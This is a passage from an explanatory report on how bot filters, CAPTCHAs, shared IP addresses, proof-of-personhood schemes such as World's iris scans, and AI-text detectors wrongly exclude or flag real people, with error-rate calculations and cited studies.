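Even within this group, some people seem to have been given puzzles more often than others. Searles and colleagues assumed that the slowest fifth of sessions were the ones with an image puzzle. On that assumption, first-year students got a puzzle in 38% of their sessions and final-year students in 13%. People creating an account got one in 24% of sessions, compared with 11% for those resetting a password. A score that relies on cookies from earlier browsing could produce this pattern if it rates familiar visitors as more likely to be human. But newcomers may also be slower with an unfamiliar form, in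 which case the study would have counted some of their sessions as having a puzzle when they didn't.

Among the online workers, average solving time rose modestly with age, by 0.09 seconds per year, so a 70-year-old would take about 4.5 seconds longer than a 20-year-old.

People giving up could be a larger problem. In a follow-up experiment, 174 of the 574 workers who started (30%) left before finishing a series of ten CAPTCHAs. Those who encountered them while filling in account forms were more than twice as likely to leave as those who had signed up to solve CAPTCHAs. But every group faced CAPTCHAs, so the experiment can't show how many people would have abandoned the same forms without them. Doubling the pay halved the dropout rate in one setting and raised it by half in the other, which suggests that the results are noisy.

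Participants in the main experiment had to solve each puzzle to continue, so its solving times come only from people who were able and willing to finish.

### Estimates of the hours lost

Two estimates of the time people spend on CAPTCHAs are widely quoted. *Humanity wastes about 500 years per day on CAPTCHAs*, Meunier's post for Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects websites, gives a daily figure in its title. The Irvine study estimates 819 million hours in total. Both estimates multiply a number of tests by the time each one takes.

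| Estimate | Tests per day | Time per test | Human time per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meunier, all CAPTCHAs | 460 million | 32 s | 467 years |
| *Dazed & Confused*, reCAPTCHA version 1 | 100 million | 9.8 s | 31 years |
| *Dazed & Confused*, reCAPTCHA version 2 | 100 million | 3.53 s | 11 years |

Meunier's daily total is about 42 times the total for reCAPTCHA version 2, because it is based on 4.6 times as many tests and 9 times as much time per test.

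Both timings could be right. The 3.53 seconds is an average over all visits, most of which required only ticking a box. The 32 seconds comes from Cloudflare's data on completed challenges after it switched to hCaptcha, whose images took the online workers 18 to 32 seconds. Students at a computing school are also faster than most people. If one visit in five required an image puzzle, the online workers' times would give an average of about 7 seconds for reCAPTCHA, doubling that estimate.

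The estimates of how many CAPTCHAs people see are much weaker. Meunier assumed that each of 4.6 billion internet users sees one every ten days. Searles and colleagues took their figure of 100 million a day from a 2010 reCAPTCHA page and held it constant until 2023. For comparison, Cloudflare now serves its own widget and challenge pages 7.67 billion times a day, though it designed the widget to work without puzzles.

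The figure of 819 million hours is also often misquoted. It combines 497 million hours for version 1 of reCAPTCHA, which made people type distorted words, and 322 million for version 2. The introduction to *Dazed & Confused* attributes the whole total to version 2, and Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) repeats this error, which overstates the version 2 figure by a factor of about 2.5.

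So these estimates support only a rough range, perhaps tens to hundreds of human years a day. Cloudflare (2022) also used the larger one to advertise Turnstile, its replacement for CAPTCHAs, promising at launch to save internet users 500 years every day.

The total time spent on CAPTCHAs is a poor measure of exclusion. A blind person who spends 51 seconds on each of three audio puzzles and then gives up without an account adds 153 seconds to the total, the same as 43 average visits in the Irvine study that each ended with an account.

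### Many people behind one address

Filters also rely on the visitor's IP address, the number that identifies a connection on the internet. IPv4, the older and still common address format, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and organisations in North America and Europe received the largest blocks decades ago. Providers elsewhere have fewer addresses per customer, so many use carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT), which puts hundreds or thousands of subscribers behind one public address. The subscribers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

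A website that blocks or slows down a shared IP address affects everyone behind it. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed studied how often this happens on Cloudflare's network. To identify shared addresses, they first gathered known examples by tracing the routes of connections from more than 9,000 measurement devices and by searching network records for labels such as "cgnat". They then trained a classifier on more than 200,000 shared addresses, 180,000 that belonged to VPNs and proxies (services that relay a user's traffic through their own addresses), and nearly 900,000 with a single subscriber. It correctly classified about 98% of the addresses they had held back for testing.

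They could then compare how Cloudflare's bot score and its customers' own rules treated the two kinds of address.

| | Shared addresses (CGNAT) | Other addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Requests labelled as bots, median address | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| Requests labelled as bots, mean | 7% | 13.1% |
| Rate limiting by websites | three times as often | baseline |

The median scores are almost equal, but the means differ because some unshared addresses send only bot traffic, while most shared ones send a little bot traffic and a lot of human traffic. By Cloudflare's own score, traffic from the shared addresses was more human on average, yet websites throttled those addresses three times as often as unshared ones.

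The likely reason is that a rate limit counts requests per address. Suppose a site slows down any address that sends more than 300 requests a minute. If 200 households share one address and each sends 5 requests a minute, the address sends 1,000 and the site slows them all down, although none of them has done anything unusual. In Giotsas, Fayed and colleagues' *An Internet-wide view of large-scale IP Sharing*, a set of slides on the same research, shared addresses send 16 times as many requests as unshared ones. The classifier used request volume to help recognise shared addresses, so it may have selected busier ones and exaggerated this ratio.

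A single bot can have the same effect. If one of 500 subscribers sharing an address runs a program that floods a site with requests, the site's owner may see one offending address and count the block as a success, even though it wrongly shuts out the other 499 people.

The score treated the two groups about equally, but the websites' rules did not. Testing a bot score for bias is therefore not enough to protect visitors, because a site can act on a cruder signal, such as the number of requests, even when a better one is available.

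The finding is convenient for Cloudflare because it attributes the problem to customers' settings rather than the company's product. The equal medians also don't prove that the score makes equally few mistakes in both groups, because nobody knows which requests came from bots. For example, a detector that catches 90% of bot traffic would label 4.5% of requests as bots on an address with 5% bots and no false positives. It would also label about 4.5% on an address with only 2% bots if it misjudged 2.8% of the human requests. The rate-limiting result doesn't depend on such assumptions, though the study doesn't report how many people the limits affected or for how long.

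The burden is greater where IP addresses are scarcer. Brazil, India and the United States have the most shared addresses, but the proportion of addresses that are shared is highest in much of Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia. African providers also put more users behind each shared address, so blocking one there probably affects more people. Mobile networks commonly use CGNAT to share addresses, and many people in these regions can only get online by phone.

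The UK's communications regulator, Ofcom, warned in 2015 that blocking one shared IP address could affect an internet provider's entire subscriber base. A site can reduce the damage by allowing more requests from addresses it knows to be shared, or by counting requests per account instead. Higher limits also let a bot behind a shared address make more requests, so reducing false positives can increase false negatives.

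### VPNs, private browsing and screen readers

VPN users share addresses too, but by their own choice or their employer's. Some want privacy or need to get around censorship. Meunier states that VPN users face more challenges than other internet users, but doesn't say how many more. The Tor network hides a user's location by relaying traffic through several computers. Searles and colleagues describe the evidence that Tor users get more frequent and harder CAPTCHAs as anecdotal.

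Websites have some reason to be suspicious of VPN users, because attackers use VPNs too, but honest users still have to prove repeatedly that they are human.

Privacy settings can cause trouble even on an ordinary connection. W3C reports that blocking or clearing cookies, or browsing in a private window, can make reCAPTCHA version 2 fall back on a puzzle for many people who use assistive technology. Smashing Magazine describes a workaround for disabled users that can fail for the same reason, because it depends on a third-party cookie, which most browsers block automatically.

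A single misjudgement by a hidden scoring system can deny blind people both the simple checkbox and the audio alternative to an image puzzle. Screen-reader users generally navigate with a keyboard, so they produce few or none of the mouse movements that may count as signs of a human. W3C notes wide reports that keyboard users no longer pass the checkbox and get an image puzzle instead. If a blind user then asks for the audio version, reCAPTCHA may refuse it because of suspected automated queries.

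It is uncertain how often hidden scores reject screen-reader users. W3C's tests on Google's demonstration page mostly succeeded, and neither W3C nor the Luxembourg portal gives a rejection rate. The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence on audio puzzles, whose failure rates have been measured. Evidence about uncommon browsers is also limited. W3C says that relatively few audio CAPTCHAs properly support all browsers and operating systems, but it does not measure how many people this stops.

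### Accounts on social networks

Social networks judge an account by what it does over time, but a suspected member can still face the same tests. W3C describes how Twitter (now X) held back posts from an account with suspicious activity until its owner had passed a reCAPTCHA challenge and answered a telephone call. A blind member might fail the first step and a deaf member the second. Requiring both steps shuts out anyone who can't complete both, whereas letting members choose one would shut out only those who can't complete either.

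W3C doesn't report how many of these suspected accounts belonged to real people. On a large network, even a very accurate detector would wrongly flag many people. If 100 million people have accounts and the detector flags 0.1% of them by mistake, 100,000 people have to prove they are human. If 2% of those people can't complete the test, 2,000 lose their accounts.

### Checks that ask less of the visitor

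Some defences avoid most of these problems because they don't ask people to perform a task. One is the honeypot, a form field that people leave empty and bots tend to fill in. Most sites hide the field, but the hotel company Hilton put a visible one on a sign-in page and labelled it as being for robots only. A screen reader can read such a label aloud.

Proof-of-work systems make the visitor's device solve a calculation that takes a few seconds. One person barely notices the delay, but an operator sending millions of requests has to pay for all the computing. The system doesn't classify visitors as human or machine, so it can't misclassify anyone, though people with old devices wait longer. Neither method can stop a patient attacker who writes a bot for one site or is willing to pay for the computation, which is one reason sites that face determined abuse still use scores and puzzles.

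## How do proof-of-personhood schemes turn real people away?

A proof-of-personhood scheme tests each person once, and websites can then accept the result instead of running their own puzzles. The best-known scheme is World, an iris-scanning project co-founded by OpenAI's head, Sam Altman. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services*, its developer describes it as more like a CAPTCHA replacement than a traditional identity system. For most people, one test would be less trouble than years of puzzles, but someone who fails it could lose access to every service that relies on it.

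Iris scanners can probably keep wrongful refusals rare, even with hundreds of millions of people enrolled. More people are likely to be excluded because they have no scanner nearby, lack the required documents, fail a face check on their phone or can't recover a lost account.

### From enrolment to recovery

*What do I think about biometric proof of personhood?* (Buterin, 2023) explains how World and several rival schemes work. Vitalik Buterin co-founded Ethereum, the blockchain many of these projects run on. World's process has four steps, and a real person can fail at any of them.

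1. **Enrolment.** The applicant installs an app that creates a private key and a matching public key. They then visit an Orb, a scanner about the size of a football, which checks that they are a live human and photographs their irises. Someone with no smartphone or no Orb within reach can't start, and the camera may fail to get a usable image of a damaged eye.
2. **Uniqueness check.** Software converts each iris image into a string of bits, called an iris code, and compares it with the codes of everyone already enrolled. A newcomer fails if the software makes a false match, taking them for someone else on the list.
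3. **Use.** The app proves to a website that the holder has the private key to one of the enrolled public keys, without revealing which one. If the website also wants a fresh biometric reading, a false non-match (a failure to recognise the same person) shuts out the real holder.
4. **Recovery.** Someone who loses their phone needs a new key. If they simply enrol again, the uniqueness check correctly recognises them and refuses them as a duplicate, unless the scheme has a separate way to restore the account.

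Other schemes replace the iris scan with a selfie, a government document or vouching by existing members. Selfie checks exclude people who lack a working camera or whose faces the software can't read, and document checks exclude people without papers. In Proof of Humanity, the applicant uploads a video, pays a deposit and finds a member to vouch for them. Other users can then challenge the video before an online jury, so an applicant whose genuine video looks fake to the jurors loses both the deposit and the credential. BrightID verifies people on group video calls. Idena requires everyone to play a CAPTCHA game at the same fixed time, which has the same problems as other CAPTCHAs and excludes anyone who can't be online then.

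### The mathematics of uniqueness

The uniqueness check is demanding because it compares each newcomer with everyone already enrolled. Let *f* be the false match rate, the probability that the software takes two different people for the same person in one comparison. If *N* people are enrolled and errors are independent, a newcomer's chance of wrongful refusal is:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*

If *f* is 1 in 10 billion, a new applicant has about a 0.2% chance of being wrongly refused when 18 million people are enrolled, roughly World's present size, and a 9.5% chance when one billion are enrolled. The expected total of wrongful refusals is about 16,000 after 18 million people have applied and about 48 million after one billion have applied.

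Face recognition makes too many false matches to check each newcomer against everyone already enrolled. At one false match per 1,000 comparisons, a good result for photos of mixed quality, a scheme would refuse 95% of newcomers once 3,000 people had enrolled.

Iris codes are much more distinctive. Codes from two different eyes differ in about half of their bits, while two scans of the same eye differ in far fewer. The software declares a match when the share of differing bits is below a threshold, so a lower threshold means fewer false matches. John Daugman, who developed the classic iris recognition algorithms, argues in *Why False Match Probability does not Accumulate in Large Database Searches* that an operator can offset the effect of a growing database by lowering the threshold slightly. The odds in this table are Daugman's, and the last two columns apply the formula above to them.

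| Threshold | Odds of a false match | Newcomers refused, 18 million enrolled | Newcomers refused, 1 billion enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 1 in 4 million | 99% | 100% |
| 0.32 | 1 in 26 million | 50% | 100% |
| 0.31 | 1 in 185 million | 9.3% | 99.6% |
| 0.30 | 1 in 1.5 billion | 1.2% | 49% |
| 0.29 | 1 in 13 billion | 0.14% | 7.4% |

A stricter matching threshold reduces false matches but produces more false non-matches. A World Bank primer on digital identity explains that biometric systems can't avoid this trade-off because two readings of the same body are never identical, so the software needs a limit on how much difference to accept. A false non-match during enrolment helps a cheat get a second credential, while one in a later check locks out the honest holder.

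### Using both eyes

A scheme can lower *f* much further by declaring a match only when both eyes match. If each eye has a false match rate of *p* and errors in the two eyes are independent, two strangers match on both eyes with probability *p*². A rate of 1 in a million for one eye becomes 1 in a trillion for the pair. If a match on either eye is enough, the rate roughly doubles, to 2 in a million.

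WorldDAO's *Biometrics*, a copy of a chapter from World's white paper, compares the two rules for three iris systems. One has the error rates that Daugman reported, another uses a leading algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, and the third is World's early, cautious estimate for scanning outdoors. Applying the formula to their one-eye error rates gives these results:

| System | False match rate, one eye | Refused at 18 million, match on either eye | Refused at 1 billion, match on both eyes | False non-match rate, both eyes |
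|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious estimate | 1 in 1 million | 100% | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| Daugman | 1 in 9 million | 98% | 0.001% | 0.03% |
| NEC | 1 in 100 million | 30% | 0.00001% | 8.8% |

The white paper concludes that a scheme for billions of people must require a match on both eyes, because the alternative breaks down after a few million users. It also reports that the performance of World's own algorithm roughly equaled Daugman's figures, even outside a laboratory. If so, false matches would cause a negligible number of wrongful refusals, even at one billion users.

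The tiny percentages hold only if the two eyes' errors are independent. Suppose the one-eye rate is 1 in a million, but strangers who match on the left eye have a 1 in 1,000 chance of also matching on the right, perhaps because drooping eyelids hide much of both irises. Then *f* is 1 in a billion, and a scheme with a billion members would refuse 63% of newcomers instead of 0.1%.

The US standards agency NIST tested an iris algorithm with one eye and with both on a database of 500,000 people, in results updated in May 2026. With both eyes, the algorithm missed 0.51% of enrolled people at a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of newcomers. Tightening the threshold to wrongly match 0.1% of newcomers raised the misses to 0.61%. With one eye, the same change raised them from 1.2% to 11.3%.

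So using both eyes makes a strict threshold practical, but the operator has to keep tightening it as more people enroll. A wrongful match rate of 0.1% with 500,000 people enrolled implies an *f* of about 1 in 500 million. If the operator kept that setting until 18 million people had enrolled, it would wrongly refuse about 3.5% of newcomers.

### How good the evidence on iris errors is

The in-house tests by World (formerly Worldcoin) are far too small to confirm error rates this low. Its *IRIS PERFORMANCE CARD* describes one test set with more than 2,000 images and about 2.6 million comparisons. Even if none had produced a false match, the true rate could still be about 1 in 900,000. The images came from only 98 people, mostly paid participants rather than World's users. Their 196 eyes give about 19,000 distinct pairs, so most of the comparisons repeat pairs already tested.

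A much larger study supports the general claim that iris scans can tell very large numbers of people apart. Daugman (2005), in *Results from 200 billion iris cross-comparisons*, compared every pair among 632,500 iris images from a Middle Eastern border-control programme covering travellers of 152 nationalities. At reasonable thresholds, the false match rate was below 1 in 200 billion. At a rate of exactly 1 in 200 billion, a system with one billion users would wrongly refuse 0.5% of newcomers, even if it scanned only one eye. This is compatible with the rate of 1 in 9 million that the white paper takes from Daugman's work, because a small change in threshold greatly changes the false match rate.

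An average could again hide differences between groups. *Ethnicity and Biometric Uniqueness* examines irises from a West African database, because earlier research had included few people of African descent. In one large American database, only 1.53% of subjects were labelled as Black or African American. The West African irises were somewhat less distinctive, but a very small change in threshold compensated for this. A scheme that used the same threshold everywhere would therefore wrongly refuse West Africans somewhat more often, unless that threshold was strict enough for them.

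A newcomer whom the software wrongly matches to someone already enrolled may find the mistake hard to correct. They can ask for another scan, which may clear a borderline match, but a scheme can't allow unlimited retries because each one also gives a cheat another chance to enrol twice. Privacy protections can make an appeal harder too, because an operator that holds no names or readable photographs has little evidence to show whether the newcomer and the enrolled person are different people.

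### World's reach in 2026

Axios reports that about 17.9 million people had signed up for World ID by April 2026, roughly 1.1 million of them in North America. The total is less than 2% of the one billion people the company planned to verify when it launched in 2023, according to a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Точна причина невідома* (2026). The report suggests that growth has been slow partly because people don't want to hand over biometric data, and notes that they also have to visit a verification site in person.

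Only one of World's three levels of verification requires Orb. EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* gives their names as of October 2026:

- Proof of Presence relies on a quick check with a phone.
- Proof of Attributes uses a government document to confirm details such as age or nationality, without disclosing who the person is.
- Proof of Human shows that the holder is a unique person, and still requires a visit to an Orb.

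Each company that uses World ID chooses which level to require. Someone in a country with no Orbs can download the app and take the phone check, but still can't use a service that requires Proof of Human.

This mattered little until recently, because few services asked for World ID. In April 2026, World announced new or expanded partnerships with Zoom, DocuSign, Tinder, Okta, Shopify and the investment firm VanEck. Tinder uses World ID to show that a real person is behind a profile, and DocuSign was testing it for signatures. In October, Zoom made World ID available to business customers, whose verified staff appear on calls with a blue badge. Nusca (2026), in *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'*, notes that companies can choose when to require the badge, for example only on sensitive calls.

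World is also offering to place Orbs in clients' offices so that workers can enrol there. This saves those workers a trip, but puts pressure on anyone who doesn't want a scan. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, points out that some of the first financial firms to try the system, or their cryptocurrency arms, have bought World's WLD token. Their adoption is therefore weak evidence that outside companies consider it necessary or reliable.

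Access to one of World's Orbs depends heavily on where someone lives. World plans to install enough of them in San Francisco, New York and Los Angeles that most residents will be within 5 to 10 minutes of one. Buterin counted only a few hundred Orbs worldwide in 2023 and doubted there could ever be one within five kilometres of everyone. World also requires a smartphone, which between 51% and 64% of people in sub-Saharan Africa had in 2023.

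Regulators in some places have blocked enrolment entirely. Biometric Update's *World ID makes case for enterprise-scale authentication, but some aren't buying it* lists Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea among the jurisdictions that have banned World or taken enforcement action against it. Some restrictions have since been lifted, so residents of a listed jurisdiction may be able to enrol today.

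Other apps face similar action. Yoti said it would halt its digital identity app in Spain on 10 September 2026, after the country's data protection authority fined it €950,000. *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10* (Rijo, 2026) reports that existing users could keep the app but would get no more updates, and that an appeal might restore it to the app stores. Such rulings may protect people from misuse of their biometric data, but people in the affected country will have fewer ways to get a credential if services elsewhere come to expect one.

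### Face checks after enrolment

Someone who has passed the Orb's scan may still have to pass a face check each time they use the credential. On Zoom, the person points their phone camera at themselves, and an app compares the image with the encrypted record from the Orb. This stops a thief from using a stolen phone, but it gives the real owner repeated chances to fail. If the check wrongly rejected the real owner 1% of the time, a worker who used it for 240 calls a year should expect two or three rejections and would have a 91% chance of at least one. A second try will usually work if the cause was poor light, but not if the software often fails to match the person's face.

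People with facial differences, such as birthmarks, scars or craniofacial conditions, report this problem with other face-recognition systems. Matt Burgess's *When Face Recognition Doesn't Know Your Face Is a Face* (Wired, 2025) describes how software at a Connecticut licensing office kept rejecting new photographs of Autumn Gardiner, who has Freeman-Sheldon syndrome, a genetic condition that affects the muscles of the face. Gardiner had gone there to change the name on a driving licence. Burgess interviewed other people with facial differences who had trouble with online identity checks.

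These are individual accounts, so they show that the failure happens but not how often. They also don't concern World, whose Orb could in principle recognise someone by their irises even if a phone can't recognise their face. Live-face checks may be harder still for some people, because the software sometimes asks them to smile, blink or turn their head to prove they aren't a photograph. Someone with facial paralysis may be unable to smile or blink.

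A government document may not help such a person. If the service compares the document's photograph with a new selfie, they still have to pass face recognition, and Gardiner ran into difficulty while trying to get the document itself.

### Lost, sold and suspended credentials

Losing a personhood credential is more serious than losing an ordinary account because each person gets only one. Someone locked out of an email service can open a new account, but a personhood scheme is designed to stop people from enrolling a second time.

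Buterin suggests letting people enrol again and cancel their old credential. This would help anyone whose phone is lost or hacked. It would also make credentials harder to sell, because buyers would know that the seller could cancel them later. Buterin expects that many people who have never heard of these schemes would scan their eyes for $30 while holding up someone else's code. A scheme without re-enrolment will refuse these people if they later need their own credential, even though they may never have understood what they sold.

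However, re-enrolment requires an Orb nearby, and it could make a false match harm two people instead of only the newcomer who is refused. The software would treat the newcomer as the returning owner of someone else's credential and might cancel that credential.

World says its latest protocol includes ways to recover an account and lets users replace a compromised key without losing access. It also no longer ties a World ID to one device. These features should reduce the harm from losing a phone, but Biometric Update's account of World's description doesn't include how many people try to recover an account and fail.

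A credential can also make another system's mistake permanent. In the design by Adler and colleagues, a holder has one fixed pseudonym at each service, which can't be linked to their pseudonyms elsewhere. The service can therefore stop suspended spammers from returning under a new name, but the same block also keeps out people whom a bot filter suspended by mistake. Adler and colleagues acknowledge the danger for people who break a rule by accident, and say that services should make their rules easy to find and understand beforehand.

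### What happened with Aadhaar in India

The largest body of field evidence on exclusion by biometric checks comes from Aadhaar, the Indian government's system of identity numbers linked to fingerprints, iris scans and photographs. Aadhaar doesn't test for machines, and it establishes which resident someone is, which a personhood credential is meant to hide. But both need to enrol each person only once and recognise them later. Buterin writes that biometrics were the only way for India to enrol so many people quickly without massive fraud from duplicate and fake accounts.

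*Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar, 2020) reports an experiment in which the state of Jharkhand required biometric authentication from people collecting subsidised food. The experiment covered 15 million beneficiaries, and the areas that introduced the requirement first were chosen at random. By itself, the requirement did not reduce leakage, meaning food that the government pays for but beneficiaries never receive. It slightly increased the average beneficiary's cost of collecting food, and it reduced benefits by 10% for people who had not previously registered an ID with the programme.

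The people who suffered that loss were missing an administrative link. They would have suffered it even if every fingerprint reader had worked perfectly, so testing only the readers would not have revealed it.

The government later used the authentication records to decide how much grain to send to each shop. Leakage then fell substantially, but so did the benefits people received. The evidence for these effects is weaker because it compares periods before and after the reform rather than randomly chosen areas. It suggests that people entitled to food can lose it even when checks reduce fraud.

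Losing subsidised food is much worse than losing access to a forum, so the size of the harm in Jharkhand doesn't apply to most uses of personhood credentials. The Jharkhand case would be more relevant if governments used such credentials to distribute aid. Adler and colleagues discuss that use and warn that screening could reduce fraud while making it harder for legitimate recipients to get help.

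### Several issuers and fallback routes

Adler and colleagues don't endorse any particular scheme. They require that a scheme limit each person to one credential and prevent both issuers and services from tracing the holder's activity across services. A government or a private organisation could issue the credentials, with or without biometrics.

About 850 million people, roughly a tenth of the world's population, have no official identity document, so a scheme based on documents would exclude them unless it offered another way to enroll. Refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. Older people may find frequent checks frustrating and stop using the services that require them. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and other users might dismiss posts by people without credentials as disinformation.

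They mainly propose having several issuers that rely on different evidence, so that someone without identity documents could use biometrics or the word of people who know them. They also want fallback procedures that are not too demanding and are tested in advance on unusual cases, and credentials that stay valid when someone changes citizenship or residence. Services could require a credential only for extra features and leave the basic service open to everyone.

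Adler and colleagues add that having no personhood credentials may exclude even more people. If AI makes strangers online harder to trust, services may demand full identity documents instead. About 3.3 billion people lack an official digital identity for online transactions, and a personhood credential might be easier for them to get.

Buterin also favours combining different kinds of scheme, because each has different weaknesses:

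| Kind of scheme | Privacy | Accessibility | Resistance to central control | Protection against fake people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vouching by other members | Low | Fairly low | Fairly high | High, if done well |
| Biometrics on ordinary phones | Fairly low | High | Fairly high | Low |
| Biometrics on special hardware | Fairly high | Medium | Fairly low | Medium |

These ratings are Buterin's judgements from 2023, not measurements. He rates vouching poorly for accessibility because a newcomer has to know an existing member, so a scheme that starts among a few hundred friends can miss whole countries. But vouching can produce a graded score, so a person with few contacts might get a low score instead of being refused. Buterin suggests starting with biometrics and then letting tens of millions of enrolled people vouch for others.

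Offering several ways to prove personhood helps less when they exclude the same people. If two methods each exclude 5% of the population, 0.25% of people can use neither when the exclusions are independent, compared with 5% when both methods exclude the same people. A refugee may have no papers, no smartphone and no local contacts, so the share of people excluded by every method is probably well above what independence would predict.

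A second way to prove personhood helps only if services accept it. Adler and colleagues note that services can choose which issuers to recognise, and World lets each company choose its level of verification. In Buterin's table, the most accessible type of check is also the least secure, so a company worried about fraud has a reason to refuse the credential that excluded people are most likely to hold.

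If a site accepts more issuers, one person could use a credential from each. A forum that accepts three issuers might give the same person three accounts. That matters little if the aim is to stop a spammer from opening 10,000 accounts, so such a forum can accept many issuers. Accepting many issuers would not work for an online vote, because a person with three credentials could vote three times.

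## Do these errors grow as AI models improve?

The release of a better language model doesn't change any essay that a person has already written. A detector with fixed software and a fixed threshold gives that essay the same verdict as before. False positives grow only if something else changes too:

- AI text may come to overlap more with human text, so that even a retrained detector can't separate them.
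- Operators may lower their thresholds to catch better imitations.
- Institutions and websites may run more checks.
- People may begin to write like AI.

So far, new models have mainly caused the best text detectors to miss some AI text temporarily, not to flag more human writing. The problem is worse for CAPTCHAs, because AI now solves many puzzles people find easy, and websites run far more checks than they did three years ago.

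### How overlap limits a detector

Total variation distance (TV), used earlier to compare one student's writing with AI output, can also compare human and machine text in general. It is 0 if both sources produce every text equally often, and 1 if no text could come from both. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, give the limit that it places on any detector at any threshold:

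share of AI text caught ≤ false positive rate + TV

Garland's inequality for individual students is the same rule. It holds because a detector flags a set of texts, and the probabilities that a human text and an AI text fall in any given set differ by at most the total variation distance (TV). At TV = 0.1, a detector that catches half of AI text must flag at least 40% of human text, and one that catches 90% must flag at least 80%. Schnell expresses the same limit as an error rate. If half of all texts are AI-written, even the best possible algorithm misjudges (1 − TV)/2 of them, or 45% at TV = 0.1.

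Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, derive a related bound on AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random AI text above a random human one:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

When the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI text is 0.1, a detector's AUROC can be at most 0.595, little better than guessing. If a school requires a detector to catch 90% of AI text with a 1% false positive rate, TV must be at least 0.89, so even a modest overlap between human and AI text makes that impossible.

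These bounds are mathematically sound, but they imply that detection gets harder over time only if models' text becomes more like human text as they advance. Sadasivan and colleagues support this assumption with a toy experiment and with estimates for GPT-2, whose larger versions produced text closer to human web text than its smaller ones did. They acknowledge that total variation (TV), the measure of closeness, is extremely hard to estimate from a limited sample.

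GPT-2 is also a poor guide to later models. It was trained only to continue web text, so larger versions imitated that text better. Companies train today's chatbots further to give helpful answers, which can make their style less like ordinary human prose even as they become more capable.

### Longer texts and repeated samples

Chakraborty and colleagues reply that a detector often has more than one sample to judge. If the samples are independent and all come from the same source, the TV between a human collection and a machine collection approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows, unless the two sources are identical. The number of samples needed is roughly proportional to 1/TV², where TV is the value for a single sample, so halving that value quadruples the number needed. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) calls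 the earlier conclusion pessimistic because it doesn't account for the number and length of the texts.

Suppose that 55% of AI posts and 45% of human posts end with a question, and that the posts differ in no other way. A single post then has a TV of 0.1. For an account with many independent posts, the binomial distribution gives these values:

| Posts from the account | TV | Human accounts flagged if the detector catches 90% of AI accounts |
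|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | at least 80% |
| 10 | 0.24 | at least 66% |
| 100 | 0.68 | at least 22% |
| 400 | 0.96 | no minimum from this bound |

This helps a social network more than a teacher, who may have only one essay. A longer essay also gives the detector more evidence, but its sentences aren't independent. As Schnell notes, extra text can't make the best possible detector worse, but it isn't guaranteed to shrink the detector's errors towards zero.

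More samples can even hurt an unusual writer. Suppose a real person ends 55% of their posts with a question, as the AI does. A detector that compares them with the average person becomes more likely to flag them as a machine as their posts accumulate. After 400 posts, it would flag this person about as often as it flags AI.

### What happened as models improved

The bound also implies that TV is at least the share of AI text caught minus the false positive rate. In the tests by Desai and colleagues, Pangram 4.1 and Gemini 4 Carbon each caught 97% of fully AI-generated documents while flagging almost no human ones, so the TV between the AI and human documents was at least about 0.97. Even when Epoch AI had models imitate particular authors, Pangram caught 90% of the imitations without flagging any human passages.

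*Hitting a Moving Target* (Ren, Raghavan and Garg, 2026) found a large difference between human and AI-rewritten text, even in single sentences from scientific abstracts. The researchers trained small classifiers on human sentences and one model's rewrites of them. On new sentences from the same sources, accuracy was almost always above 89%, which requires a total variation distance (TV) of at least 0.78.

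The classifiers did much worse on text from models they had not been trained on. One trained on text from Llama 3.3 detected only 55% of the text from another open model, gpt-oss-120b. Pangram had been nearly perfect on older models, but after OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it classed only 34% of that model's abstracts as AI-written or AI-assisted. A new version of Pangram in May did much better.

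That recovery suggests that the text had been distinguishable from human writing all along, but the old version had not learned the difference. If the abstracts had been indistinguishable from human ones, an update could have caught them only by flagging many human abstracts too. The size of the initial failure is uncertain, because Pangram reported catching 99.5% of GPT-5.4's text at the time. Ren and colleagues suggest that text length or an unfamiliar prompt may explain why the results differ.

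General-purpose models have become better at both producing and recognising AI text. Across 61 models, Desai and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between general capability and detection accuracy. GPT-5.2, from 2025, was 75% accurate at judging who wrote the prose, about halfway between the earlier figures for GPT-4o and Claude Fable 5.2. Current models also leave recognisable traces in their writing. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

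Some people's writing may still overlap with AI output. Schnell argues that human writing has no single distribution, because a schoolchild in an exam and a novelist revising a paragraph write very differently. Even if the TV between two large collections is 0.97, the distance between AI output and one student's lab reports could be much smaller.

There is also a hint that false positives are more common in recent writing. Gemini 4 Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that were published after the models' release and that Pangram 4.1 had labelled human. If people wrote them all, that is about 50 times the rate for older text. But newer models may have written some of the articles, and there is no way to check whether they did.

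### Lower thresholds

A better model's text may get lower detector scores even if it remains distinguishable from human text. An operator can then either miss more AI text or lower the threshold and flag more people. Suppose detector scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for human text and 4 for AI text. A threshold of 2.36 catches 95% of AI text and flags 0.9% of human text. The table shows what happens if new models lower the average AI score.

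| Average AI score | AI text caught at the old threshold | Human text flagged at the old threshold | Human text flagged if the operator still catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 3 | 74% | 0.9% | 8.8% |
| 2 | 36% | 0.9% | 36% |

An improvement in AI models doesn't change honest writers' risk of being misclassified as machines if the detector's threshold stays fixed, but it multiplies that risk by about 40 if the threshold is adjusted to keep catching the same share of AI text.

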